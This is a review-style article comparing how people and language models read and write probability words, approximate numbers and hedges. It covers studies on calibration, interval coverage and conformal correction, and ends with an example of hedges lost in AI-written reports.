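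Better counting alone did not make the models use these words for the same ranges as people do. The models more often picked a word that was literally true, such as "most" for 60% of the squares, but people who read "most" tend to imagine a higher figure.

### Asking a model for the range itself

*Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models* (2023) has the design closest to a test that nobody seems to have run. For comparison with models' interpretations, 25 Mechanical Turk workers gave a percentage, or a range of percentages, for words such as "few", "some" and "most". They gave these three words wider ranges than "no" and "all", and their range for "some" was closer to "few" than to "most". The missing test would replace the words with "about 2,300" and ask for a lowest and highest value instead of percentages.

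The test would be easy to run because the sentences and human ranges from Mechanical Turk already exist. It would be harder to know how far to trust the answers. A model asked for a minimum and maximum might apply a rule, such as plus or minus 10%, that it doesn't use when summarising a news story. Given the inconsistencies that Wong and colleagues found, it would be sensible to ask in a second way too, for instance by giving the model a true count of 2,150 and asking whether "about 2,300" was a fair description.

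Asking a model the same question repeatedly won't necessarily show how unsure it is of the range an approximate number covers. In the *CogGym* experiments, a model's repeated answers varied so little that the researchers instead asked models to state a spread of likely human answers. People's ranges for "about 2,300" vary widely, so a model that always answered "2,260 to 2,340" would match the typical reader almost exactly but could still be wrong about what a particular user meant.

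For "on the order of", researchers would have to start with people, since there are no human ranges to compare a model's with.

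## How language models and people turn probability words into numbers

Since the 1960s, researchers have been collecting the numbers people assign to probability words, though nobody has measured how people read "on the order of". Several teams have given language models the same words and compared their numbers with people's. Some conclude that models follow people closely, and others that models differ from people on most of the words. The findings conflict less than the conclusions do, because the teams used different standards for what counts as a match.

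### Kent's scale and its gaps

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board that worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled a State Department official who had read the estimate and assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%, though all of them had agreed to the wording.

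Kent and a colleague responded with a scale that tied five phrases to numbers.

| Phrase | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

The ranges leave gaps from 12 to 20% and from 60 to 63%, so an analyst who thought an event had a 15% chance had no phrase for it. Kent deliberately gave "possible" no odds. Analysts were to use it only for things they could neither rule out nor put a number on, and were never to strengthen it, as in "serious possibility". But Kent admitted that in ordinary speech "possible" also means a low chance, somewhere below 40, 30 or 20%.

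Kent's scale never became compulsory. Some of his colleagues laughed at it, and those he called the "poets" objected that it gave language a false precision. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a survey within the intelligence community that found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

### What people usually mean

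Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, pooled 20 studies of 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers, yet the average probability they gave most expressions varied only modestly from study to study. "Possible" was an exception, as some people put it near zero and others near 50%.

Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" to a probability word cuts its distance from the nearer end of the scale by about half. A negation such as "un-" moves the word to about half its original distance, but measured from the opposite end. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points below 100%, then "very likely" should be 15 points below 100%, or 85%, and "unlikely" should be 15 points above zero, or 15%.

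So "unlikely" falls below 30%, the mirror image of "likely" at 70%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, likewise found that most positive expressions were closer to 50% than their negative counterparts. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967), 188 people put "quite likely" at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%, rather than the 21% that symmetry would give. Kent meant about 25% by "unlikely", so many readers would have taken the word to mean a lower probability than he intended.

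People can disagree widely about what a probability word means even when its average reading is stable. In *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022) pooled 21 studies and found that results for 29 of 35 expressions differed between studies by more than chance. They also cite an experiment in which individual readings of "likely" ranged from 50 to 95%. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants, in which answers varied most for "realistic possibility". The UK officially defines that phrase as 40 to 50%.

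### Eleven words and nineteen models

The broadest comparison with models is *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, which Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic published in August 2026. They used Mosteller and Youtz's averages as the human standard and tested 19 models on 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models included OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, three Claude 4.5 models, and small open models such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers gave each model an expression with no sentence around it and asked for the probability that the event would happen, as a whole number from 0 to 100. In another condition, they also asked for a few sentences explaining the number. They sent each prompt ten times.

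On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people did. For "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", the numbers barely differed from one model to another and were close to people's. The models tended to give the other words higher numbers than people did, both positive ones like "likely" and negative ones like "unlikely". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

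But people are split on what "possible" means, and few may mean the average of 37%. If one group took it to mean 50% and another took it to mean 5%, an average of 37% would put about seven in ten people in the first group. A model that answered 50% would then agree with the majority. The real answers are surely messier, but an average is least useful for "possible", which is also the word with the biggest difference in averages.

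Several models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, gave much more varied numbers for "possible" when they had to explain their answers. The researchers suggest that the models may have been switching between the same two readings that divide people. They did not test whether the answers formed two clusters, and ten answers per model would be too few to detect clusters reliably.

It is also unclear whether models inflate the numbers they give for negative words more than those for positive ones. When models gave only a number, the upward shift was on average 2.1 points larger for negative words, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. For the median model it was 0.9 points larger, and when models explained their answers the difference was no longer significant. Petridis and colleagues call the extra bias suggestive. The evidence for a general upward shift is much stronger, since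 the shift appeared for both kinds of word and in both conditions.

Explaining usually made each model's answers more consistent, but it increased the differences between models and did not remove the upward shift. It also caused some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes put "impossible" at 50% and at least once at 90%. gpt-oss-20b estimated how likely the prompt's wording was to occur in ordinary text instead of answering the question, so it gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%. Such answers reflect confusion about the task more than an unusual understanding of the word, but they still count towards a model's average.

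### Why "likely" and "unlikely" do not add up to 100

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether opposite words divide the scale evenly. They added the average for a word to the average for its opposite and subtracted 100:

*D* = μ(unlikely) + μ(likely) − 100

If "likely" averaged 80 and "unlikely" 20, *D* would be zero. A negative *D* means that the two words together fall short of 100.

| Pair | People | Models |
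|---|---|---|
| impossible / certain | −2 | −0.1 |
| very unlikely / very likely | −7 | −4.3 |
| improbable / probable | −16 | −8.8 |
| unlikely / likely | −15 | −4.3 |

Mosteller and Youtz's halving rule fits the human figures well. If "likely" means 70%, the rule puts "unlikely" at 15%. The two add up to 85%, a gap of −15 from 100%. Adding "very" halves the gap to −7.5, because the rule puts "very likely" at 85% and "very unlikely" at 7.5%. Models do not follow the rule, since their gap is the same with and without "very". The rule would give a gap of −4.3 for "likely" and "unlikely" only if "likely" meant more than 91%.

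The models' figures for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 95.7, compared with 85 for people. The models' total is closer to 100, which makes their scale more symmetrical, but it still differs from how people use the words. If both words shifted equally, the models put each one a little over 5 points higher than people do, though the totals don't show how much each word shifted. Models also varied, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points for this pair, so some must have been a good deal closer to people than the average was.

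The researchers warn that a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may assume a lower risk than the model meant. This would follow if models mean the same probability when they write a word as when they read it, which the study's remaining experiment tested.

### From a number to a word and back

In the round-trip test, researchers gave a model a number, such as 43, and asked for a word or short phrase for that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If the model called 43 "about even" and then put "about even" at 50, the error would be 7. They ran the test five times with each of 30 randomly drawn numbers, for 150 round trips per model.

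Two reference points help to interpret the errors. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 on average. Even a perfectly consistent model will make some errors if it uses only a few different numbers. If it uses *k* numbers, each in the middle of an equal band of the scale, then each band is 100/*k* wide, and a random point in a band is on average a quarter of the band's width from the middle. The lowest average error is therefore 25/*k*, or 1.7 for a model that uses 15 numbers.

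| Model | Average error | Lowest error for the numbers it used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 | 2.1 |

The large models are fairly consistent, and within most families the smaller ones do worse. GPT-5 had an average error of 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini 9.0 and GPT-5.4 nano 26.8. Four models did worse than answering 50 every time, and one of them, Mistral 7B, did no better than a random shuffling of its own answers. GPT-5.4 nano chose its phrases about as consistently as many better models did, so its errors seem to come from turning words into numbers.

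A low error shows that a model is consistent, but the model may still use words differently from people. The study has no human scores for the test, so it is hard to say whether an error of 4.5 is better than a person would manage. The prompt gave "likely", "almost certain" and "unlikely" as examples, which may have steered models towards common phrases that are easy to convert back into numbers.

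### Seventeen words and larger differences

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) reached a less favourable verdict in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, a preprint later published in *npj Complexity*. They tested five models that are now old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Llama 2, and ERNIE-4, which was trained mostly on Chinese text. The human answers came from a survey of 123 people, reported in the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*. The models saw the probability words in short passages rather than on their own.

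In the preprint, GPT-3.5 differed from people on 11 of 17 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. In the published version, the figure is 13, according to Ballon's article *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, from the researchers' institute. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable", "unlikely" and "little chance". Both models matched people on "about even", and GPT-4's medians for "almost certain" and "highly likely" were the same as people's.

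*We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% while a reader assumes about 65%. In the survey, the middle half of people's answers for "likely" ran from 65 to 75%, so 80% is slightly higher than most people would say. For "unlikely", the middle half ran from 10 to 30%, so a model could be 10 points from the median without being unusual.

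The team also replaced neutral wording with "he" or "she". The GPT models' answers became less varied, and for some expressions, such as "highly likely", they were all the same number. In the preprint, both pronouns had this effect and produced almost the same estimates, although Kejriwal's article could leave the impression that the effect comes from changing "he" to "she". According to Ballon, the researchers' explanation is that sentences with gendered subjects are more formulaic in the training text. This is plausible but would need a separate test.

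Asking in Chinese changed some answers much more. GPT-4's median moved by 10 points for "highly likely" and by 40 for "we doubt", while GPT-3.5's moved by 65 for "we doubt". ERNIE-4, when asked in Chinese, differed from people by 40 points on "we doubt". Translation may explain the large differences on "we doubt", because a common Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect", which implies that something is likely. The survey asked people about English expressions, so these results can't show whether ERNIE-4 misreads Chinese or reads it as Chinese speakers do.

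In another experiment, GPT-4 had to choose words for probabilities it could work out from data. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens and asked how likely the next one was to be below 99, with options from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". Twelve of the 20 were below 99, which suggests a chance of about 60%. GPT-4 did better than chance on all four measures of consistency but fell well short of a perfect score on most. It often chose the same phrase across a series of questions that called for increasing confidence. Reasoning step by step clearly helped on only one measure.

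### When a model's own belief gets in the way

When a probability word appears in a real sentence rather than alone, readers also have to separate the speaker's confidence from their own knowledge. If Maria believes it is "likely" that Lima is the capital of Peru, a reader judging how sure Maria is should ignore the fact that Lima is the capital. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether people and models can do this in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*.

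The researchers first asked 94 people and ten models how probable a speaker thought a statement was when the speaker used one of 14 expressions. Nobody could check the statements, such as Maria's belief that her boss has two pets. Each answer's score was the share of people who had given the same answer, so always giving the most common human answer would score 27.6%. Individual people averaged 17.6%, GPT-4 24.4% and Gemini 25.4%. Seven of the ten models did better than the average person, while the small models OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B did much worse.

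The score rewards typical answers, and models' answers cluster around the typical one while people's are spread out, so this result doesn't mean that the seven models understand the words better than people do. Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*, studied 23 phrases in investment and medical advice. According to Belem and colleagues, GPT-4 differed from people about as much as people differed from one another, or less.

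The researchers then switched to easy trivia statements, half of them true and half false. For the six best models, the average answer was 7 points lower when the statement was false, even though the speaker had used the same words. People showed a much smaller difference. The models' gap reached 49.5 points for "possible", so their own beliefs about the statement seem to have determined how they interpreted this ambiguous word. In a check with 400 school science statements, every model except Gemma 2B showed a gap of 6 to 17 points.

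This could affect summaries. In an example from June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines for two similar passages in which scientists thought a claim "probable". For the claim that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. For the false claim that early vaccination raises the chance of autism, it mentioned only a "possible link". A reader of the two headlines would not know that the scientists had expressed the same confidence in both claims, though many editors would welcome the caution about vaccines.

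All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models. Petridis and colleagues' results can't show whether it does, because their prompts contained no speaker and no claim for a model to believe or doubt.

### Why one study finds agreement and another divergence

Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from their statistics. Petridis and colleagues compared averages and how the words ranked, and a model can do well on both even if its numbers are several points too high. Tang and colleagues counted a word as divergent if a statistical test could distinguish the model's answers from people's. The test can detect small differences, in the spread of the answers as well as in the middle. GPT-3.5 counted as divergent on "probable" with a median only 5 points from the human one. Both studies found that models' numbers closely matched people's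 for words such as "almost certain" or "certain" but were higher for "likely".

The human estimates used as standards also differ. Mosteller and Youtz's figures are averages from 20 studies, while Tang and colleagues used one survey that people answered through social media. Even large collections disagree about easy words such as "impossible," which averages 1% in Mosteller and Youtz's collection and 7% in that of Vogel and colleagues. A model that answers 0% would therefore be 1 percentage point off the first average and 7 points off the second.

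The two studies have no models in common and presented the words differently. Newer models may really have come closer to people, but Tang and colleagues found GPT-3.5 closer to people than GPT-4, which had a better command of language in general, so a more capable model isn't necessarily closer. Running current models on both sets of prompts, and comparing the results with both human standards, would show whether the models or the methods explain the difference between the studies.

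For someone reading a single sentence, differences between people probably matter more than the average difference between people and models. That average difference is about 5 percentage points, while individual readings of "likely" run from 50 to 95%. Because readings vary this much, a model that uses one fixed number for each word leaves out most of what is known about the word, which is a reason to treat the word as a distribution of probabilities.

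*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most dramatic claim of divergence, reporting a value of 36% for GPT-4o's "very likely", compared with 85% for people, and zero for its "likely". The researchers chose the values that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were correct, given the words in those answers. They did not ask it what the words mean. A model could read "very likely" as 85%, as people do, and still use it in answers that are usually wrong. The lowest value in their table is exactly 0 and the highest exactly 1, which suggests that they rescaled the results. The zero therefore need not mean that every "likely" answer was wrong.

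## Whether the numbers and hedges models write match what they know

How well a model writes approximate numbers and hedges needs to be tested separately from how well it reads them. If a model writes that a crowd was "probably about 2,300, or between 2,100 and 2,500", the number, the range and the hedge could each mislead readers about what the model knows. In the studies so far, the roundness of a model's number is a poor guide to its precision, most ranges are too narrow, and the quality of the hedges depends on the model and on how the user asks.

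### Round percentages for investors

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked four OpenAI models to advise 1,000 invented clients. For each client, the model chose from 20 investment products and gave the percentage of the client's money to put into each. The instructions didn't call for round numbers, but 89 to 100% of the percentages were multiples of 5, depending on the model. A model with no preference for round numbers would give a multiple of 5 about 20% of the time.

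When the researchers required the models to search the web first, the share fell to between 63 and 69% for the three GPT-5.4 models, but only from 100 to 96% for the older GPT-4o. The GPT-5.4 models may have copied the style of the sharper figures they found online, so the drop doesn't show that they had become more certain. Such copying would fit Tabach's observation that a model gave more precise answers when its instructions contained a sharp number.

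These percentages are recommendations, so there is no true value to compare them with. Human advisers probably also prefer 25% to 23%, but the study did not include any. Models favour round numbers in other tasks too. In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) had a model grade 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100, and it favoured multiples of 5. Models also seem to favour multiples of 5 when they state their confidence as a percentage, according to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*.

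### Sharp numbers with nothing behind them

Models do the opposite when asked for a random number. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked open models for a random whole number from 1 to *N* and calculated the exact probability of each answer instead of sampling. The study compared models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. In the table, 1.00 means that a group of numbers has the same total probability as it would if every number were equally likely. The figures are medians and exclude the endpoints 1 and *N*.

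| Numbers | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30: multiples of 10 | 1.12 | 0.06 |
| 1 to 30: other multiples of 5 | 1.33 | 0.59 |
| 1 to 100: multiples of 10 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| 1 to 100: other multiples of 5 | 1.10 | 0.16 |

Tuned models often settled on one sharp number. When the reply had to start with "Answer:", the tuned version of Gemma 3 4B chose 17 from the numbers 1 to 30 with a probability above 99.9%. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 79% in the same range, while Qwen3-8B was split between 15 and 17.

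Ansari's models differed from those Ross and Lo tested, but the two habits are compatible. People usually write portfolio shares as round numbers and usually choose numbers that aren't round when they want them to look random. A model could follow both customs without any information about how precise its numbers are.

This is why a round number is such weak evidence of a model's precision. If a model writes that 2,300 people marched, it may have rounded a count of 2,312, made a rough guess, or produced the kind of number that such sentences contain. A sharp number is no more reliable. People tend to read a number like the 17 as exact, but the model hasn't measured anything. To find out how precise an estimate is, a user has to ask for a range.

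### Ranges for questions about powers of ten

Ranges are easier to test, because a researcher can measure how often they contain the true answer. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs are Overconfident* with FermiEval, a set of questions to be answered to the nearest power of ten. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The questions come from Science Olympiad, a school competition, and the researchers used 500 for training and 500 for testing. For each question, a model chose two whole numbers, *L* and *U*, and stated with a given confidence, such as 99%, that the answer lay between 10ᴸ and 10ᵁ.

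On average, the 99% ranges contained the true answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely increased how often the ranges were right. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the true answer 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%.

To take width into account as well, the researchers used the Winkler score, which penalizes both width and misses:

score = (*U* − *L*) + (2/*α*) × (distance from the true value to the range)

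Here *α* is the share of ranges expected to miss the true value at the stated confidence, which is 0.01 for a 99% range. The distance is zero if the range contains the true value. Lower scores are better. If the true exponent is 13, a 99% range from 11 to 12 scores 1 + 200 × 1 = 201. A range from 10 to 14 scores 4, and one from 0 to 40 scores 40.

The factor 2/*α* rewards honest ranges. Moving the upper end outward by a small step adds the length of the step to the score, but subtracts 200 times that length whenever the true value lies beyond the new end. The step therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of a value beyond that end is more than 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The same is true at the lower end. The expected score is best when the range leaves a 0.5% chance outside each end, as a 99% range should.

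GPT-4o-mini's average score for 99% ranges was 238. Since 36% of the ranges missed and each power of ten outside a range adds 200 to the score, the average miss must have been about three powers of ten, or a factor of a thousand. A few enormous errors may account for much of this, because answers in the set can be anywhere from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

### Widening the ranges to fit past errors

Epstein and colleagues then corrected the ranges with conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to decide how much wider its future ranges should be. It has four steps:

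1. Have the model give ranges for *n* questions with known answers.
2. For each question, calculate max(*L* − *y*, *y* − *U*), where *y* is the true value. This is how far the true value lies outside the range, and it is negative if the value lies inside.
3. Sort the results from lowest to highest and take the one at position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up. For 500 questions and 99% ranges, this is the 496th.
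4. Move both ends of every new range outward by that amount.

If the new questions are of the same kind as the old ones, on average at least 99% of the corrected ranges will contain the true value. In the experiment, coverage came close to the stated level for all three commercial models tested. The average Winkler score for 99% ranges fell by 59%, from 293 to 119, although the paper's abstract gives 54%.

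The correction can make a range useless. If the 496th result is 6, a range from 10¹¹ to 10¹² becomes one from 10⁵ to 10¹⁸. The method also widens every range by the same amount, no matter how hard the question is for the model, and it requires a set of similar questions with known answers, which ordinary users don't have.

### Whether the model knew better

A further test on GPT-4o-mini comes closest to showing that a model's written range leaves out some of what it knows. The researchers looked at the probability the model gave to each exponent as its answer, instead of asking it for a range. They collected the most probable exponents until their combined probability reached the target.

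| Target | Coverage of the ranges the model wrote | Coverage based on its internal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The internal probabilities were still too confident, but much less so than the written ranges. However, the Winkler score at the 90% level worsened from 28 to 33, so the extra width added more to the score than the better coverage removed.

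Epstein and colleagues suggest that the ranges are narrow because a model leaves out the tails, the unlikely values at both ends of its distribution. They call this the perception tunnel. In their account, each time the model answers, it uses a random slice of its full distribution as if it were the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 99% range will cover 0.99 × 65%, or 64%, and a 90% range will cover 59%. GPT-4o-mini's 99% and 90% ranges covered 64% and 63%, so the hypothesis explains why coverage hardly changes with the stated confidence.

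A simpler explanation is that the model has learned to write ranges of the usual width whatever confidence the user asks for. Asking the same question many times could help decide between the two explanations. If the tunnel hypothesis is right, each answer reflects a different slice of the full distribution. The researchers prove that combining the ends of many ranges in the right way would then recover that distribution, but they do not report testing this.

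### Coverage in 2026

The commercial models in FermiEval were small and cheap, and are now old. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 newer models on 1,000 forecasting questions from news stories, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search older news articles before giving a 90% range. Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. Newer models generally did better than older ones in the same family.

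For most models, the ranges contained more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. The models gave wider ranges when their estimates were less accurate, so the widths partly reflected how difficult the questions were, but they didn't widen the ranges enough.

The ranges that ordinary users see probably contain the true value less often than these figures suggest. When the researchers didn't specify a confidence level, coverage fell to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Few users ask for a 90% range, and a model that gives a range unprompted may not include a confidence level. When asked for the population of Montreal in 2027, GPT-5.1 gave 4.76 million, with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. A reader can't tell whether that is a 50% range or a 95% range.

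The worst results come from Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They asked 11 models for 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. They calculated the answers from raw data so that models couldn't just recall published figures. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, with 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

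The wording of the questions may have contributed to these results. The sample question on conscientiousness asks for a "95% confidence interval", which in a survey normally describes the error from questioning a limited number of people. That error is small in a large survey, so a model that read the phrase this way would give a narrow range even if it was very unsure of the percentage.

Hobor and colleagues corrected the ranges with a version of conformal prediction that keeps the width of each new range proportional to the width of the model's original one. For questions with known answers, they divided the error of each estimate by the width of its range and used the results to choose a multiplier. If the multiplier is 2 and the model estimates a crowd at 2,300 with a range from 2,200 to 2,400, the new range extends 2 × 200 on each side, from 1,900 to 2,700. After the correction, coverage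 was close to 95% in most cases.

More reasoning had no clear effect on coverage in this study. In the forecasting study, it raised coverage from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 but had no lasting effect for GPT-5.1. Reasoning may help more when a model has a trend to extrapolate than when it lacks the relevant fact.

Not every study finds overconfidence. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) asked six models to predict effects that economists had measured. Five models' 80% ranges contained the reported effect between 74.7 and 82.9% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from 80%. Only GPT-5.1, at 65.3%, was clearly overconfident. These effects may be easier to bracket because they are on a common scale, so a model can base its range on their usual size. But in *CausalDS* (2026), where models estimated effects by analysing data, every model's 95%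 ranges contained the effect less than 95% of the time.

| Study | Stated confidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, powers of ten | 99% | about 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues, population statistics | 95% | 9 to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, news forecasts | 90% | 61.5 to 79.1% |
| *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* | 80% | 65.3 to 82.9% |

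The table shows that a range's stated confidence is a poor guide to how often it contains the true answer, unless someone has tested the model on similar questions. The questions differ too much to use the table to rank the models.

### Turning hedges into scores

Hedges are harder to test than ranges because a researcher must first decide how much confidence each hedge expresses. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had four models write answers at five levels of confidence, from certainty to refusal. Mechanical Turk workers scored the confidence of 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100. The researchers then trained a small program to predict the human scores. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5.

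The program is a good guide to an average reader but doesn't show how much readers disagree. Five workers scored each sentence, and the researchers kept only 12,762 of the 50,000 scores, discarding those too far from the average for the intended level. This removed careless answers, but also answers from any careful readers who understood a hedge in an unusual way.

With this program, Tao and colleagues tested a range of models on short factual questions. They asked each question plainly, then with an instruction to hedge when unsure, and then with a request for a percentage. The table gives results for SimpleQA, a hard set on which GPT-5-mini got only about 20% of the answers right. Calibration error is the expected calibration error defined earlier, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer expresses more confidence than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than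 chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and measure | Plain question | Told to hedge | Asked for a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, calibration error | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5, calibration error | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5-mini, calibration error | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, AUROC | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5, AUROC | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini, AUROC | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

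Tao and colleagues conclude that models are aware of their uncertainty but need an instruction before they express it in hedges. This fits Claude Sonnet 4, whose hedges improved greatly when it was instructed, but not GPT-5, whose hedges hardly changed. GPT-5's percentages still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, so it had useful information that its hedges left out. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were informative, but its percentages were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Judging GPT-5 only by its hedges, or Claude Sonnet 4 only by its percentages, would have given a misleading picture of what the model knew.

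Some of the improvement in calibration may come from refusals, because the researchers left out answers such as "I don't know" when they calculated calibration error. If the instruction to hedge made a model decline more of the hardest questions, its error would fall even if its hedges were no better. Refusals can't explain the better AUROC in the same way, because the researchers included them in that calculation as answers with zero confidence.

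The researchers also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to hedge according to how well its repeated answers agreed. On plain questions from an easier set, NQ-Open, its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28 and its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, its calibration error fell only from 0.778 to 0.755. Telling the original model to hedge lowered the error more, to 0.715.

### Internal, stated and perceived confidence

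The November 2026 study *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* compared hedges with other signs of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. It covered 23 versions of small and medium-sized open models, which answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. The researchers measured confidence in four ways:

- the probability the model gave to its chosen letter, A, B, C or D
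- how often the same letter came up in ten attempts
- the hedge it wrote, converted into a range of probabilities
- the percentage it stated

The internal letter probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by the repeated attempts, the hedges and then the percentages. The confidence the models expressed in words therefore differed from their internal confidence, though averages can't show by how much on each question. Models were sometimes too cautious, expressing less than 25% confidence in an answer when guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time.

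Asking for a hedge also made the internal probabilities less well calibrated. Their average calibration error was 0.11 when the model gave only a letter, but 0.28 when it also wrote a hedge after seeing five examples. The examples may have caused part of the increase. One gives the correct answer that antihistamines treat allergies, but with "very little confidence", which could teach a model that the hedge need not fit the answer. Either way, how researchers ask a question can change the internal confidence they measure.

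Letter probabilities aren't available when a model writes an answer in its own words. In a smaller test without answer options, the researchers instead used the average probability of the words in the answer. This average had a calibration error of 0.54, compared with 0.49 for the hedges, so both were poor. A word's probability partly reflects how natural it sounds in the sentence, which has little to do with whether the answer is true.

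The study measured how much confidence readers perceive in a hedge by asking up to ten native speakers of each language for the lowest and highest probability that a sentence seemed to express. The average range was 39 to 61% across 80 English sentences, 47 to 69% in Italian and 34 to 60% in Japanese. The researchers attribute such differences to language and culture, but a model had written the sentences separately in each language, so the Italian ones may have been worded more confidently. Models were best calibrated in English, although the difference from French was not statistically significant.

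The poor result for percentages may not apply to larger models. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the calibration error was 0.07 for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.34 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester did better than all the models. But when Tao and colleagues asked GPT-5 for percentages on SimpleQA, its error was 0.43. Differences in question difficulty probably explain much of the gap. GPT-5 answered 77% of the *ConfidenceBench* questions correctly, and a model that always sounds confident will look well calibrated on questions it usually gets right.

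## What happens to hedged numbers in AI-written reports and automated checks

A well-hedged number can lose its hedge before anyone uses it. An AI system that writes research reports may summarise a document, copy its figures into a table and calculate new figures from them, and each step can drop some of the uncertainty. Some developers use a second program to check the report against its sources. That program needs a rule for how far a rounded or hedged number may differ from the source. If the rule is too strict, the program rejects fair rounding, but if it is too loose, the program can accept a wrong number because of a word like "about".

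### A constructed example: the cost of 2,000 cases

Suppose a health agency reports "on the order of 2,000 cases" of an infection. One model summarizes this as "about 2,000 cases". Another enters 2,000 in a table under "Cases". A third multiplies the 2,000 by a treatment cost of $1,340 per case and reports a total of $2,680,000.

Suppose also that the agency used "on the order of" in its scientific sense. The ranges for the first two steps below come from Ferson and colleagues' illustrative rule for that sense and their formula for "about".

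| Step | Wording | Cases | Cost at $1,340 per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | on the order of 2,000 cases | 1,000 to 10,000 | $1.34 million to $13.4 million |
| Summary | about 2,000 cases | 1,922 to 2,078 | $2.58 million to $2.78 million |
| Table | 2,000 | 2,000 | $2.68 million |
| Calculation | $2,680,000 | 2,000 | $2.68 million |

Most of the hedge is lost in the summary, where the change is easy to miss because "about" looks like plain English for "on the order of". The table removes the rest for most readers, since people usually take a bare number as exact. A scientist might still apply the significant-digits convention and read 2,000 as 1,500 to 2,500, but the multiplication removes that clue too. The total has three significant digits, so the convention implies a range of $2,675,000 to $2,685,000, or 1,996 to 2,004 cases.

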